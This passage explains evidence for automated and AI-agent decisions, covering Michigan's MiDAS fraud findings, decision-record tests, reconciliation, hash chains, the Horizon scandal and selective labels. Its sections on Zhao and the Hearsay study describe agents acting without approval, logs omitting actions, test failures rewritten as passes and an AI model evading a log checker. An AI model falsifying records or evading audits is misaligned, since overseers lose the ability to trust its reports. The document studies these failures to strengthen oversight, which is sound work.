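| First review, automatic findings only | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, findings resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, findings that also went to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
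| Final review, all findings | 62,784 | 70% |

The overall share comes from the 43,928 reversals reported by SBAM, a Michigan small-business association. The agency counted 49,910 people, fewer than the number of cases because some people had more than one. Its review excluded 4,955 cases that claimants had already appealed. The reviewed and appealed cases total 67,739. The federal court wrote of 67,740 "individuals", which is probably a count of cases.

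According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. The agency was judging its own work, so its account needs some caution. If it is right, the software often detected a real overpayment, and the agency then made the much more serious finding of fraud binding without evidence for it.

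The agency reversed findings less often when an investigator had handled them, but it still reversed 44% of those. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure the investigators' contribution, because the agency may have sent them a different kind of case.

### Who made the finding?

According to Bridge Michigan (2024), the state eventually admitted that no one had checked the software's conclusions. The evidence in the federal case was more mixed. The claimants dropped their allegation that there had been hardly any human review and argued instead that the review had been cursory. The agency estimated that only 14.8% of the findings were potentially automatic, although by its own totals the computer made 64% of them. The two figures presumably use different definitions, since an employee could open a case and leave the finding to the software.

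MiDAS's log recorded the name of whoever moved a case from one stage to the next, or "batch" if the software moved it. In one case, an employee entered a man's old answers and opened the file, and about four hours later "batch" moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". Another employee swore that she had decided the case herself, using the information she "would have had at the time". The log is better evidence than her statement, which describes a reconstruction, because the software recorded each move as it happened, long before the lawsuit.

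An employee's name in the log doesn't prove that a decision was properly made binding either. In a different claimant's file, employees' names appeared beside every relevant entry but one, and an examiner swore that he had made the finding with his manager's approval. The claimant, who had been living in a homeless shelter, later won her appeal. Staff could apply the same decision trees as the software, so an entry with a person's name might reflect no more thought than one marked "batch".

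### What the courts did about it

Claimants first sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August. A 2017 settlement led to the full review, in which examiners overturned every fraud finding that rested on a failure to respond. In 2020, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan saw "strong evidence" that the built-in procedures failed basic requirements of due process. But it refused to let the claimants sue as one class, because the notices, the wage data and the amount of human involvement varied from person to person.

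The remaining claimants then lost against two agency supervisors in a 2023 appeal, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The appeal judges granted the supervisors immunity without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional. The courts also differed on when a finding became binding. The lower court thought the agency had already taken away the claimants' rights when it issued the notices, while the appeal judges pointed out that the findings became final only after 30 days without a protest. In their view, a claimant who never opened her online account lost her case because she didn't answer the questionnaire and then didn't protest the notice.

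Claimants did better in the state courts. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages for such violations of their constitutional rights if state law offered no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people received final approval in January 2024. By then some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Carr also writes that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the findings when people began to challenge them.

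### Reasons must date from the decision

American federal courts judge a federal agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, not on reasons it supplies afterwards. The rule goes back to *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court case. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court restated it in 2020, allowing agencies to elaborate on their original reasons but not to add new ones. The justices explained that the rule makes agencies accountable and spares their opponents from having to answer reasons that keep changing. If the original explanation is too thin to review, a court can ask the agency for a fuller one.

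Suppose the benefits office stops a payment because of wages in May, and the claimant proves that the wages were not hers. The office then discovers that she had an unreported lodger. That might justify a new decision, with a new notice and a new chance to reply, but the office can't use it to justify the old one.

The *Chenery* rule binds US federal agencies but does not apply to private lenders. EU law imposes a general duty to state reasons, and the EU's Court of Justice treats missing reasons as a separate defect, whether or not the decision was lawful in substance. In Australia, where a statute requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on the important facts and refer to the evidence for those findings.

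### What a sufficient record contains

Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, has turned these legal ideas into a general test for decision records. It applies to matters that nobody can settle by inspection or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. A record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things with it:

- explain why the organisation reached the result
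- see how far anyone may rely on the result
- work through the decision again, or see why that is impossible
- challenge it

Brandes derives the ten questions in the table below from these four uses. He justifies each question by asking which use would fail without its answer. For instance, nobody could repeat the decision without the rule, or challenge it without a route of appeal. The argument is persuasive for each question separately, but Brandes does not prove that the ten together are enough.

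He also separates four properties that people often confuse. Form is whether the required fields exist, are filled in and agree with each other, which software can check. Adequacy is whether the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Truth is whether the decision happened as the record states, which can only be checked against evidence from outside the record, such as a log kept by someone else. The merits are whether the decision was right. A sufficient record can document a wrong decision, and it helps a reviewer find the mistake.

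### What automatic checks miss

Brandes tested his own record format by planting 164 defects, one at a time, in three invented records. He checked the records against the format's schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have. The check caught all 51 defects in which he had deleted a required main field. It caught none of the other 113, in which he had emptied an answer, removed a field required only for certain types of decision, or broken a link between two parts of the record. Because Brandes designed both the format and the defects, the results only illustrate what such a check can detect and do not estimate how often it would catch errors in practice.

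Brandes also found that the schema accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were empty. Five example records distributed with the format passed every check, including three stricter checks he added, even though they were template text that gave the same appeal instructions for a disputed data label as for a piece of software. He also rewrote a record so that a split vote appeared unanimous. The altered record passed every check and read convincingly, and only the log of the system in which people had voted could have exposed the change.

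Brandes then tried the ten questions on a format that he had not designed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when restricting content or accounts, and to send a version of each statement to a public database. He graded the database's format himself. A language model then applied his grading rules to 25 real statements, each from a different platform.

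| Question | Does the database format allow an answer? | Full answers in 25 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was the claim, and who made it? | Partly | 7 |
| 2. Why was it not already settled? | No | 0 |
| 3. What material did the decider use? | Fully | 7 |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Fully | 25 |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Fully | 7 |
| 6. What was the result, where does it hold and for how long? | Fully | 25 |
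| 7. What does the result not establish? | Partly | 0 |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | No | 1 |
| 9. Can someone repeat the decision? | No | 0 |
| 10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

The format has a field for why the content broke the rule, yet 18 of the 25 statements did not explain this anywhere in their free text. The number was 24 on a stricter reading, which Brandes adopted partway through and reports alongside the original one. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty", which a check for blank fields would accept.

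The missing appeal route is less serious than it looks because only the public version of the statement lacks it. The Act requires platforms to include it in the statement they send to the user, which Brandes did not examine. The sample is also small, with 23 of the statements from a single day. Brandes checked the language model's grades, but no second person coded the statements independently. No one has tested whether a record that answers the ten questions helps readers challenge a decision more successfully. The test is therefore a reasoned proposal, with some evidence that existing records fall short of it.

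### What the person must be told

An office's complete record does not help a claimant who never sees it. European law gives people two rights to an explanation, but neither entitles them to the whole record. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and it has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

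The GDPR gives a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone operator that refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to Privacy Laws & Business (2025), the court required a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" that lets the person understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it may have to show the protected information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests.

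The limits of Article 86 are still uncertain. In *Yettel Bulgaria*, which was still pending in October 2025, a Bulgarian court asked whether the article lets consumers demand an explanation of the algorithm used to calculate their phone bills, and whether judges can demand the source code.

The right to an explanation affects what the benefits office needs to put in its letters. A letter that says only "our system identified an overpayment" gives the claimant almost no information. If it names the employer, the month and the amount, she can check them against her payslips. The office can include these details only if its supplier passes them on, and the SCHUFA case shows the problem that arises when a supplier withholds such information.

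### Two records of the same decision

The two invented records below describe the same decision at the benefits office. The claimant reported no wages for May, but the software found wages under her name. Both records have an entry for every question, so both would pass a check for blank fields.

| Question | A usable record | An empty record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | On 3 June the matching software flagged wages of 1,400 for May; the claimant had reported none | Possible overpayment |
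| 2. Why unsettled | Name and birth date agree, but the addresses differ; nobody has asked the claimant | Case required review |
| 3. Material | Wage record 5518 and the May claim form; no payslip | System data |
| 4. Who decided | Caseworker 17, authorised on 4 June to stop a single payment | Authorised officer |
| 5. Rule | Wages above 600 end entitlement for that month; the caseworker treated name and birth date as enough to identify her | Applicable regulations |
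| 6. Result | Overpaid for May; the June payment stops; the claim stays open | Overpaid, stop payment |
| 7. Not established | That she meant to mislead, or that the office overpaid her in other months | Other matters |
| 8. Depends on | The wages being hers | Data being correct |
| 9. Repeatable? | The comparison with the limit, yes; the judgment about the address, no | Yes, see system |
| 10. Challenge | Payslips or a letter from the employer, to the appeals desk, within twelve months | Contact the office |

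If the wages turn out to belong to a stranger with the same name, the usable record documents a wrong decision. It also shows the appeal official the mistake, which is that the caseworker noticed that the addresses differed and went ahead without asking. With the empty record, the official would have to investigate from the beginning. The entry under question 7 also stops anyone from later reading "overpaid" as "fraudulent", an inference that MiDAS made automatically.

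Software could fill in the flag, the wage record, the caseworker's authority and the appeal route, and the caseworker would then write only why the case was uncertain and how the rule applied. At five minutes each, the 500 monthly flags would take about 42 hours. The office might be tempted to save that time with a menu of ready-made reasons, but the records would then soon resemble the empty record. A supervisor should also compare a sample of the records with the wage data system's access log. If the log shows that caseworker 17 never opened record 5518, the remark about the addresses came from another source.

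## What evidence shows that the action carried out was the action approved?

Even a complete decision record can't show what the organisation did next. In the benefits office, the case-management software records the caseworker's approval, the payment system records the instruction to stop the payment, and only the bank's records show that the money didn't arrive. Any of these three events can happen without the other two.

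An office finds such gaps by reconciliation. Staff or software match the entries in one record with those in another, one at a time, and follow up every entry that has no match. The table shows four hypothetical claims from the June payment run.

| Claim | Caseworker approved | Payment system ordered | Bank's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Stop the June payment | Stop the June payment | No June payment |
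| 102 | Stop the June payment | Nothing | June payment made |
| 103 | Nothing | Stop the June payment | No June payment |
| 104 | Stop the June payment | Stop all payments | No June payment |

Each column contains three stops, so a manager who compared only the totals would see no problem. Staff who check each approval for the order and bank entry that should follow will find claim 102, where the office never carried out its decision, but they will miss claim 103, which has no approval. To find it, someone also has to list the claimants who were due money and received none, then look for an approval for each missing payment.

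Claim 104 has an entry in every column, so it would pass both searches if staff matched only the claim numbers. But the caseworker approved withholding one payment, and the system ordered payments stopped indefinitely. The difference doesn't show in June's bank record because it first affects the claimant in July. Staff therefore also have to compare what each entry covers, such as the payment, the amount and the dates.

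The office can compare approvals with orders before the payment run, in time to save claimant 103's money. The comparison with the bank's statement can only be made after the run, but it is the only one that uses a record written outside the office. The statement must be the bank's own account of what it paid, because the payment file the office sends to the bank only repeats the office's instructions.

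### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

Reconciliation tests a claim, and organisations often word their claims too loosely to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts the methods of professional auditors to AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks such as sending email by itself. The typical promise in the chapter is that "a person approves every external email". Under Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable only if it specifies four things:

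- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The organisation has to settle all four before anyone examines the evidence. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails immediately because it specifies no policy, period or record.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one covered action broke the policy. It is supported only if every covered action complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. A violation that consists of an absence, such as a missing approval, can be established only if the record that should contain the approval is complete for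 the period.

Under this strict rule, one stray email among ten thousand contradicts the claim, whereas a financial auditor might treat an error of that size as immaterial. Zhao deliberately leaves out materiality and sampling. An organisation that expects occasional mistakes should probably claim a rate, which an auditor could test on a sample, instead of promising that every action will match its approval.

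### An email that a person "approved"

In Zhao's worked case, invented for teaching, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's policy P-7, version 3, requires each external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash (a short code computed from the file), and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent.

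The auditable version of the promise covers such emails for March 2026. It is narrower than the original because it omits emails without attachments and lets one approval cover several documents for one recipient. The three relevant records come from the agent, the authorisation server, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The case then covers five states of the evidence.

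| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | All three records agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and the server logged the approval first | This email met the policy |
| C | The agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window, the gateway shows delivery, and a complete server log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
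| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost that hour of the server's log in a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state A, the settings show what the agent could do but not what it sent. An organisation that answers a complaint by describing its approval feature offers this kind of evidence.

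State C decides the claim. The policy required a grant on the server, and there was none. Someone may well have clicked "yes" in the chat window, and Zhao doesn't conclude that the user didn't want to send the email. But the agent wrote that confirmation itself, and the case follows a draft internet standard for agent permissions that does not treat such a confirmation as authorisation on its own.

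State D also has no grant on record, but the verdict differs because the missing log might have contained one. Zhao would report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict on the email. In state E, a person may have used the agent's account, the agent may have sent the email outside its logged route, or the log may have dropped the entry. To tell which happened, the auditor would need another record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the gateway.

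### Tying the approval to its exact content

The grant in state B is convincing because it specifies the recipient and the attachment. If someone had swapped the attachment after the approval, the hash computed by the gateway would not have matched the hash in the grant. An approval that read only "send the summary to counsel" would have applied to either document.

The benefits office can do the same without cryptography. The approval for claim 104 should state the claim, the June payment, the amount and the end date, and the payment system should reject any order that exceeds those terms. Zhao likewise advises the firm to have its gateway check the grant before delivery. Catching a mismatch before payment is better for the claimant, but the office still needs to reconcile payments with approvals afterwards in case the check fails.

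Even a precise approval doesn't show that the person understood what they approved. Zhao suggests that people approve a defined batch of actions together, because confirming each one separately may encourage automation bias. That works for a lawyer sending ten documents to one client, but it works poorly for the benefits office, because a caseworker who approved flags as a batch would almost certainly approve some wrong ones.

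*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes software that links each decision to its execution. One component decides whether an agent may act. The systems that control the network, identities, devices and data then carry out that decision, and a single evidence record ties it to what each of them did. If any system involved in the action fails to confirm its part, the action does not go ahead. Tallam tested the core of the decision engine and found that its evidence could be reconstructed in every trial, but left a test of the whole system with a working agent for later. Such a record would make a case much easier to follow, but it would come from the organisation's own software, so the benefits office would still need the bank's statement.

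### Why identical records can't settle a claim

Zhao argues that AI agents make three conditions necessary, and proves each from a small model. Two versions of the same month illustrate the central idea. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log lists only a and b in both versions, although the claim that every email had a valid grant is true only in the first.

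As with Janssen's criterion for legal findings, an auditor who has only this log must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the auditor can avoid error only by answering "undecidable".

The first condition is that a record outside the agent's control covers its actions. If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any such record, no reliable rule can ever return "supported". A gateway that every email must pass through removes this possibility for emails, because any extra email would appear in its record.

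The second condition is that the independent records show that a person approved the exact content of each action. If only the agent recorded the approval, or the approval left out the recipient, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved that action.

The third condition is that the log must be complete as well as have integrity. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were written, and signatures can help to show that. In the second history, the entries for a and b are genuine and unaltered, and their signatures are valid, but email c is missing from the log.

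Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. One covered action is enough if the grant log is complete and contains no grant for that action, no matter how many other records are missing. Poor records therefore prevent anyone from confirming an organisation's claim, but an outsider with one well-documented case may still be able to disprove it.

The proofs depend on these assumptions:

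- The agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their records, but never record an action that the agent did not take.
- Independent writers record accurately whatever passes through them, and the audited team can't alter or forge their records.
- An approval from a signed-in account really comes from the account's owner.
- A record described as complete contains every event of its kind for the period.

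The first assumption is generous to the agent. Without it, the three negative results would still hold, because dropping it only adds histories that could have produced the same records. The finding in state C would be weaker, however, because the link between the agent and the delivered email rests partly on the agent's own entry. The third assumption fails wherever staff share passwords.

In the email case, the server and the gateway are independent of the agent only in that other teams run them, since all three belong to the same firm. That is enough to catch a faulty agent or a careless team, but a court might reasonably ask whether a senior manager had authority over all three. Zhao also points out that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that nobody has yet tested the method on real records with known violations.

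### What a hash chain can and can't expose

Software suppliers often describe their logs as tamper-proof, usually because the logs use a hash chain. Each entry has a code computed from its own content and the previous entry's code. The toy version below uses arithmetic that a reader can check. Each entry contains the number of a claim whose payment the system stopped. The system multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the claim number and keeps the last two digits as the new code. For the first entry, the previous code is zero.

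| Entry | Claim stopped | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0 × 7 + 101 = 101 | 01 |
| 2 | 103 | 1 × 7 + 103 = 110 | 10 |
| 3 | 104 | 10 × 7 + 104 = 174 | 74 |
| 4 | 110 | 74 × 7 + 110 = 628 | 28 |

Suppose a manager wants to hide the unapproved stop on claim 103 and changes entry 2 to claim 102. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 09 for that entry, while the log still shows 10. If the manager also replaces the 10 with 09, entry 3 no longer matches, because its code should now be 67 instead of 74. The manager has to recalculate every later code, including the last, which becomes 79. The chain is then consistent again, and no one can detect the change from the chain alone.

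The office can close this gap with an outside checkpoint, such as sending the latest code to an auditor every evening. The auditor then has 28 on record and will notice if the chain ends in 79. The checkpoint has to be kept where the manager can't reach it. It protects only the entries made before it, so with daily checkpoints someone could still rewrite the entries made since the previous evening.

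| What someone does to the log | Chain alone | Chain with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or deletes entry 2 and leaves the other codes | Exposed | Exposed |
| Changes entry 2 and recalculates every later code | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Removes the last entry | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Writes a false entry at the time of the event | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Never writes the event | Not exposed | Not exposed |

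The toy rule is easy to cheat because claim 203 would give entry 2 the same code as claim 103. Real hash functions produce far longer codes, and their designers aim to make finding a second entry with the same code infeasible. But no improvement to the function helps with the last two rows of the table.

If the system also stopped the payment on claim 107 and logged nothing, the chain would still run 01, 10, 74, 28, and the auditor's checkpoint would still match. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission, because an unlogged event gets no number. The office would find out from the bank's statement, which would show that claimant 107 got no money.

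### Twenty-eight false records with valid seals

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a sealed log with an outside one, using coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. A program called a harness passes messages between the AI model and its tools and records what happened. The researchers sealed one harness's log with a hash chain, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness's own chain flagged none of the 28 records.

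A second log, written by a process that the harness could not control, recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs started and the files changed. The researchers compared this log with the harness's record and found all 28 discrepancies, counting anything that appeared only in the second log as an omission and anything that appeared only in the harness's record as an addition.

This result follows almost directly from how a hash chain works, and the researchers knew in advance which records were false. Their later tests give a better idea of how the method would perform for an auditor. On 115 altered records from runs with another company's model, the comparison caught 109. It also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when the researchers allowed only the exceptions they had named beforehand, which covered text that a harness may legitimately write itself. False alarms fell to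 one when they added exceptions after reading the records, so that figure is less trustworthy.

Dai and colleagues then finalized every rule before running a third company's model. This time the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for added or changed text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions found real gaps in 15 of those 84. One widely used harness accepts only one tool request per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. These omissions were not deliberate, and each of the 15 records looked complete.

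Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect altered records. Twenty human volunteers read the 115 altered records from the first set of runs, with three people reading each record. The majority of the three noticed something wrong in 37% of the altered records. They also suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. One AI reader detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones, while another detected 85% but wrongly suspected 42%.

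The outside log also has weak points, and one directly affects the benefits office. In one test, the researchers rewrote failed software tests as passes before either the model or the record received the result, so a log of the messages contained the same false results. The outside log exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because it had separately recorded the test program's exit code. Similarly, if the benefits software shows a caseworker a stranger's wages, even a perfect log of her screen will repeat the error, and only outside evidence, such as a payslip, can correct it.

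An AI model with access to the checking rules also tried to get additions past the check. It succeeded 35 times by reusing genuine sentences from the same record. A stricter version of the check stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

The method assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. For one set of runs, the researchers compared the log with the model provider's own copies of 708 exchanges, and all of them matched. The experiments covered five harnesses and 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, so the percentages don't carry over to benefits or lending. The weakness the researchers found may still be common among agents, since none of the 16 agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

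### Horizon: a shortfall with only one record

The British Post Office had people prosecuted over figures from a system that it and its supplier controlled. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches, kept their accounts on Horizon, Fujitsu software that calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt and sometimes as theft. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions, and many of those convicted went to prison for theft or false accounting.

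In December 2019 the English High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by about 550 sub-postmasters. The judge found that faults in the Horizon accounting system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change and delete branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. Sub-postmasters could not dispute a shortfall in Horizon itself and had to telephone a helpline instead.

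If a branch had £5,000 less in its till than Horizon's total, the sub-postmaster might have taken the money, or a fault or a remote change might have raised the total by £5,000. The account and the till would look the same either way, so the shortfall alone couldn't show which had happened. An investigator would have needed other evidence, such as a customer's receipts, Fujitsu's list of known faults or its record of remote changes. The two Fujitsu records were the most likely to clear the defendants, who did not control them.

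Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). This presumption replaced a stricter rule in section 69 of a 1984 statute, which required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice.

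In February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases, because a lone defendant can hardly find a hidden flaw in a large organisation's software. She withdrew the proposal and returned in March with a milder one, under which courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. Otherwise, they would have had to satisfy themselves that it was reliable.

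She withdrew that amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, reported that the minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure, as Parallel Parliament records. He also read out comparisons the minister had sent him. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, systems must pass formal tests before a court can rely on their output. He observed that criminal courts in both countries were still functioning.

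The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). That is a fair objection to section 69, given how much evidence now comes from computers. It has less force against the March amendment, which would have required no proof when nobody disputed the evidence.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved its draft amendments, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. It signed a set of amended rules at its next meeting, but its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) do not mention the computer evidence proposal. The draft aims only to improve compliance with two existing sections of a 2003 statute, one on business documents and one on machine output that depends on information supplied by a person. Neither section requires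 a prosecutor to show that the program itself worked, so the presumption that it did would survive even if the draft were adopted.

The older Capture cases show why this still matters. Capture, the accounting program some branches used before Horizon, ran on computers that were not networked. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that it had depended on corrupted floppy disks and a faulty program. By then the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office was opposing the appeal, although it had earlier said it held no information on the system. In the same debate, as Parallel Parliament records, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone harmed by a computer fault could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

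## What evidence shows how a decision turned out for the person?

The approval, the payment order and the bank's statement may all show that the benefits office stopped a claimant's June payment, even though it based the decision on someone else's wages. To find out how the decision turned out, the office also has to check whether it affected the claimant, whether it was correct and, if not, whether anyone repaired the harm. The office needs different records for each of these checks.

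| Question | Records that help to answer it | What those records can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the effect occur? | The bank's confirmation that it paid or did not pay; a reply or log-in that shows the claimant received the notice | A posting record shows only that the letter left the office |
| Was the decision correct? | Payslips, the employer's answer, an appeal result, a random audit | Most people never appeal, and nobody audits most cases |
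| Did anyone repair the harm? | The back payment; confirmation from every recipient of the finding that it has corrected its files | Rent arrears, borrowing and illness in the meantime |

### Repairing the copies

Suppose the claimant wins her appeal and the office pays her the missing money. By then, the office may have sent the label "overpaid" to a debt collector and the city's housing department, and engineers may have copied it into the data they use to retrain the scoring software. Each copy can lead to another decision against her. The copy in the training data can also affect other people, because the next version of the software will learn from the mistake as though it were a confirmed overpayment.

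Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording how an organisation communicates a decision and which new processes the decision triggers, since its consequences can cascade. The office therefore needs to list everyone who receives the finding, starting on the day of the decision. After a successful appeal, staff can use the list to ask each recipient to confirm the correction. Article 19 of the GDPR similarly requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

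### Results that nobody sees

A decision often determines whose results anyone can observe. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where "label" means the result a model tries to predict. Bail decisions have the same problem, because a court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge has released him.

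The gap distorts any test that uses only the visible results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. Retraining can increase the distortion. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which the model accepts only people with one characteristic, and all of them have good outcomes. Retraining on those people alone pushes the weight on that characteristic to the highest value the model allows, because the data contain nobody without it.

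Analysts can try to estimate missing results using the results of similar people. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them all and accepts 60, of whom 54 repay. Analysts could reasonably assume the same 90% repayment rate for the other 40 only if the officer learned nothing from the interviews about who would repay. Without that assumption, anywhere from 54 to 94 of the 100 applicants would have repaid if all had received loans.

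Judges, too, may notice things that aren't in any file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then support only a range of estimates. To get an exact estimate, the analyst must assume that the decision was unrelated to the result among people with the same recorded details, and each such group must include some people whose results are known.

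The problem is easier to solve for a benefits office. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between results that exist but are hidden and results that exist only if the decision-maker says yes. A refused loan applicant has no loan to repay, so no investigation can discover whether she would have repaid it. The lender could learn more only by lending to some people it would normally refuse. In the benefits office, the result already exists, and an official can find out whether the wages belong to the claimant by asking for payslips. The office can check the 9,500 claims that the software did not flag in the same way.

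### Why successful appeals don't give an error rate

Suppose the caseworkers confirm all 500 flags in a month, including 100 that are wrong. Ten of the wrongly flagged people appeal. Nine win, and the tenth loses, perhaps because they couldn't get a payslip from a former employer. The success rate on appeal is 90% and the error rate among the flags is 20%, but nobody could work out the error rate from the appeal results. If 300 flags had been wrong and the same ten people had appealed, the office would have seen the same results.

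If the appeals desk decided the nine successful appeals correctly, at least nine of the 500 flags (1.8%) were wrong. The 90 people who wrongly lost money and did not appeal may have missed the letter, found a job, or assumed that the office knew better. An office that counts silence as agreement would report 491 correct flags when the true number is 400.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate the error rate itself, the office can draw 50 of the 500 flags at random and investigate each one fully. Say it finds that 10 are wrong. Its best estimate is then 20%, and the usual formula gives the margin of error:

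1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

The office can therefore be about 95% confident that between 9% and 31% of the flags are wrong, or roughly 45 to 155 a month. (The true margin is slightly smaller, because the 50 audited flags are a tenth of the total.) The range is wide, but unlike the appeal figure, it covers people who never complained. Auditing 200 flags would halve the margin, and the office could do this by combining four monthly audits, provided the system had not changed in between.

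The selection of files has to be random, because supervisors who pick out files that look odd will miss the mismatches where the system was confident. The auditor also needs evidence from outside the file, such as payslips.

The office needs a separate sample of the unflagged claims. If it checked 100 of them and found no overpayments, a common rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) would put the upper limit on the overpayment rate among these claims at about 3%. The software could still be missing as many as 285 overpayments a month.

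### Denials and appeals in American health insurance

American health insurance has unusually good public data on appeals. Much of it concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. These insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Some use AI to review the requests, but the published figures don't separate decisions made by software from those made by staff.

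KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports 4.1 million full or partial denials, or 7.7% of all decisions. It also covers traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, usually after a hospital stay. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers claims that patients or doctors submit after treatment, for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

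| Decisions | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | About 9% |
| Nursing facility admissions, 19 Medicare Advantage organisations, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | About 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | About 2% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% | About 0.1% |

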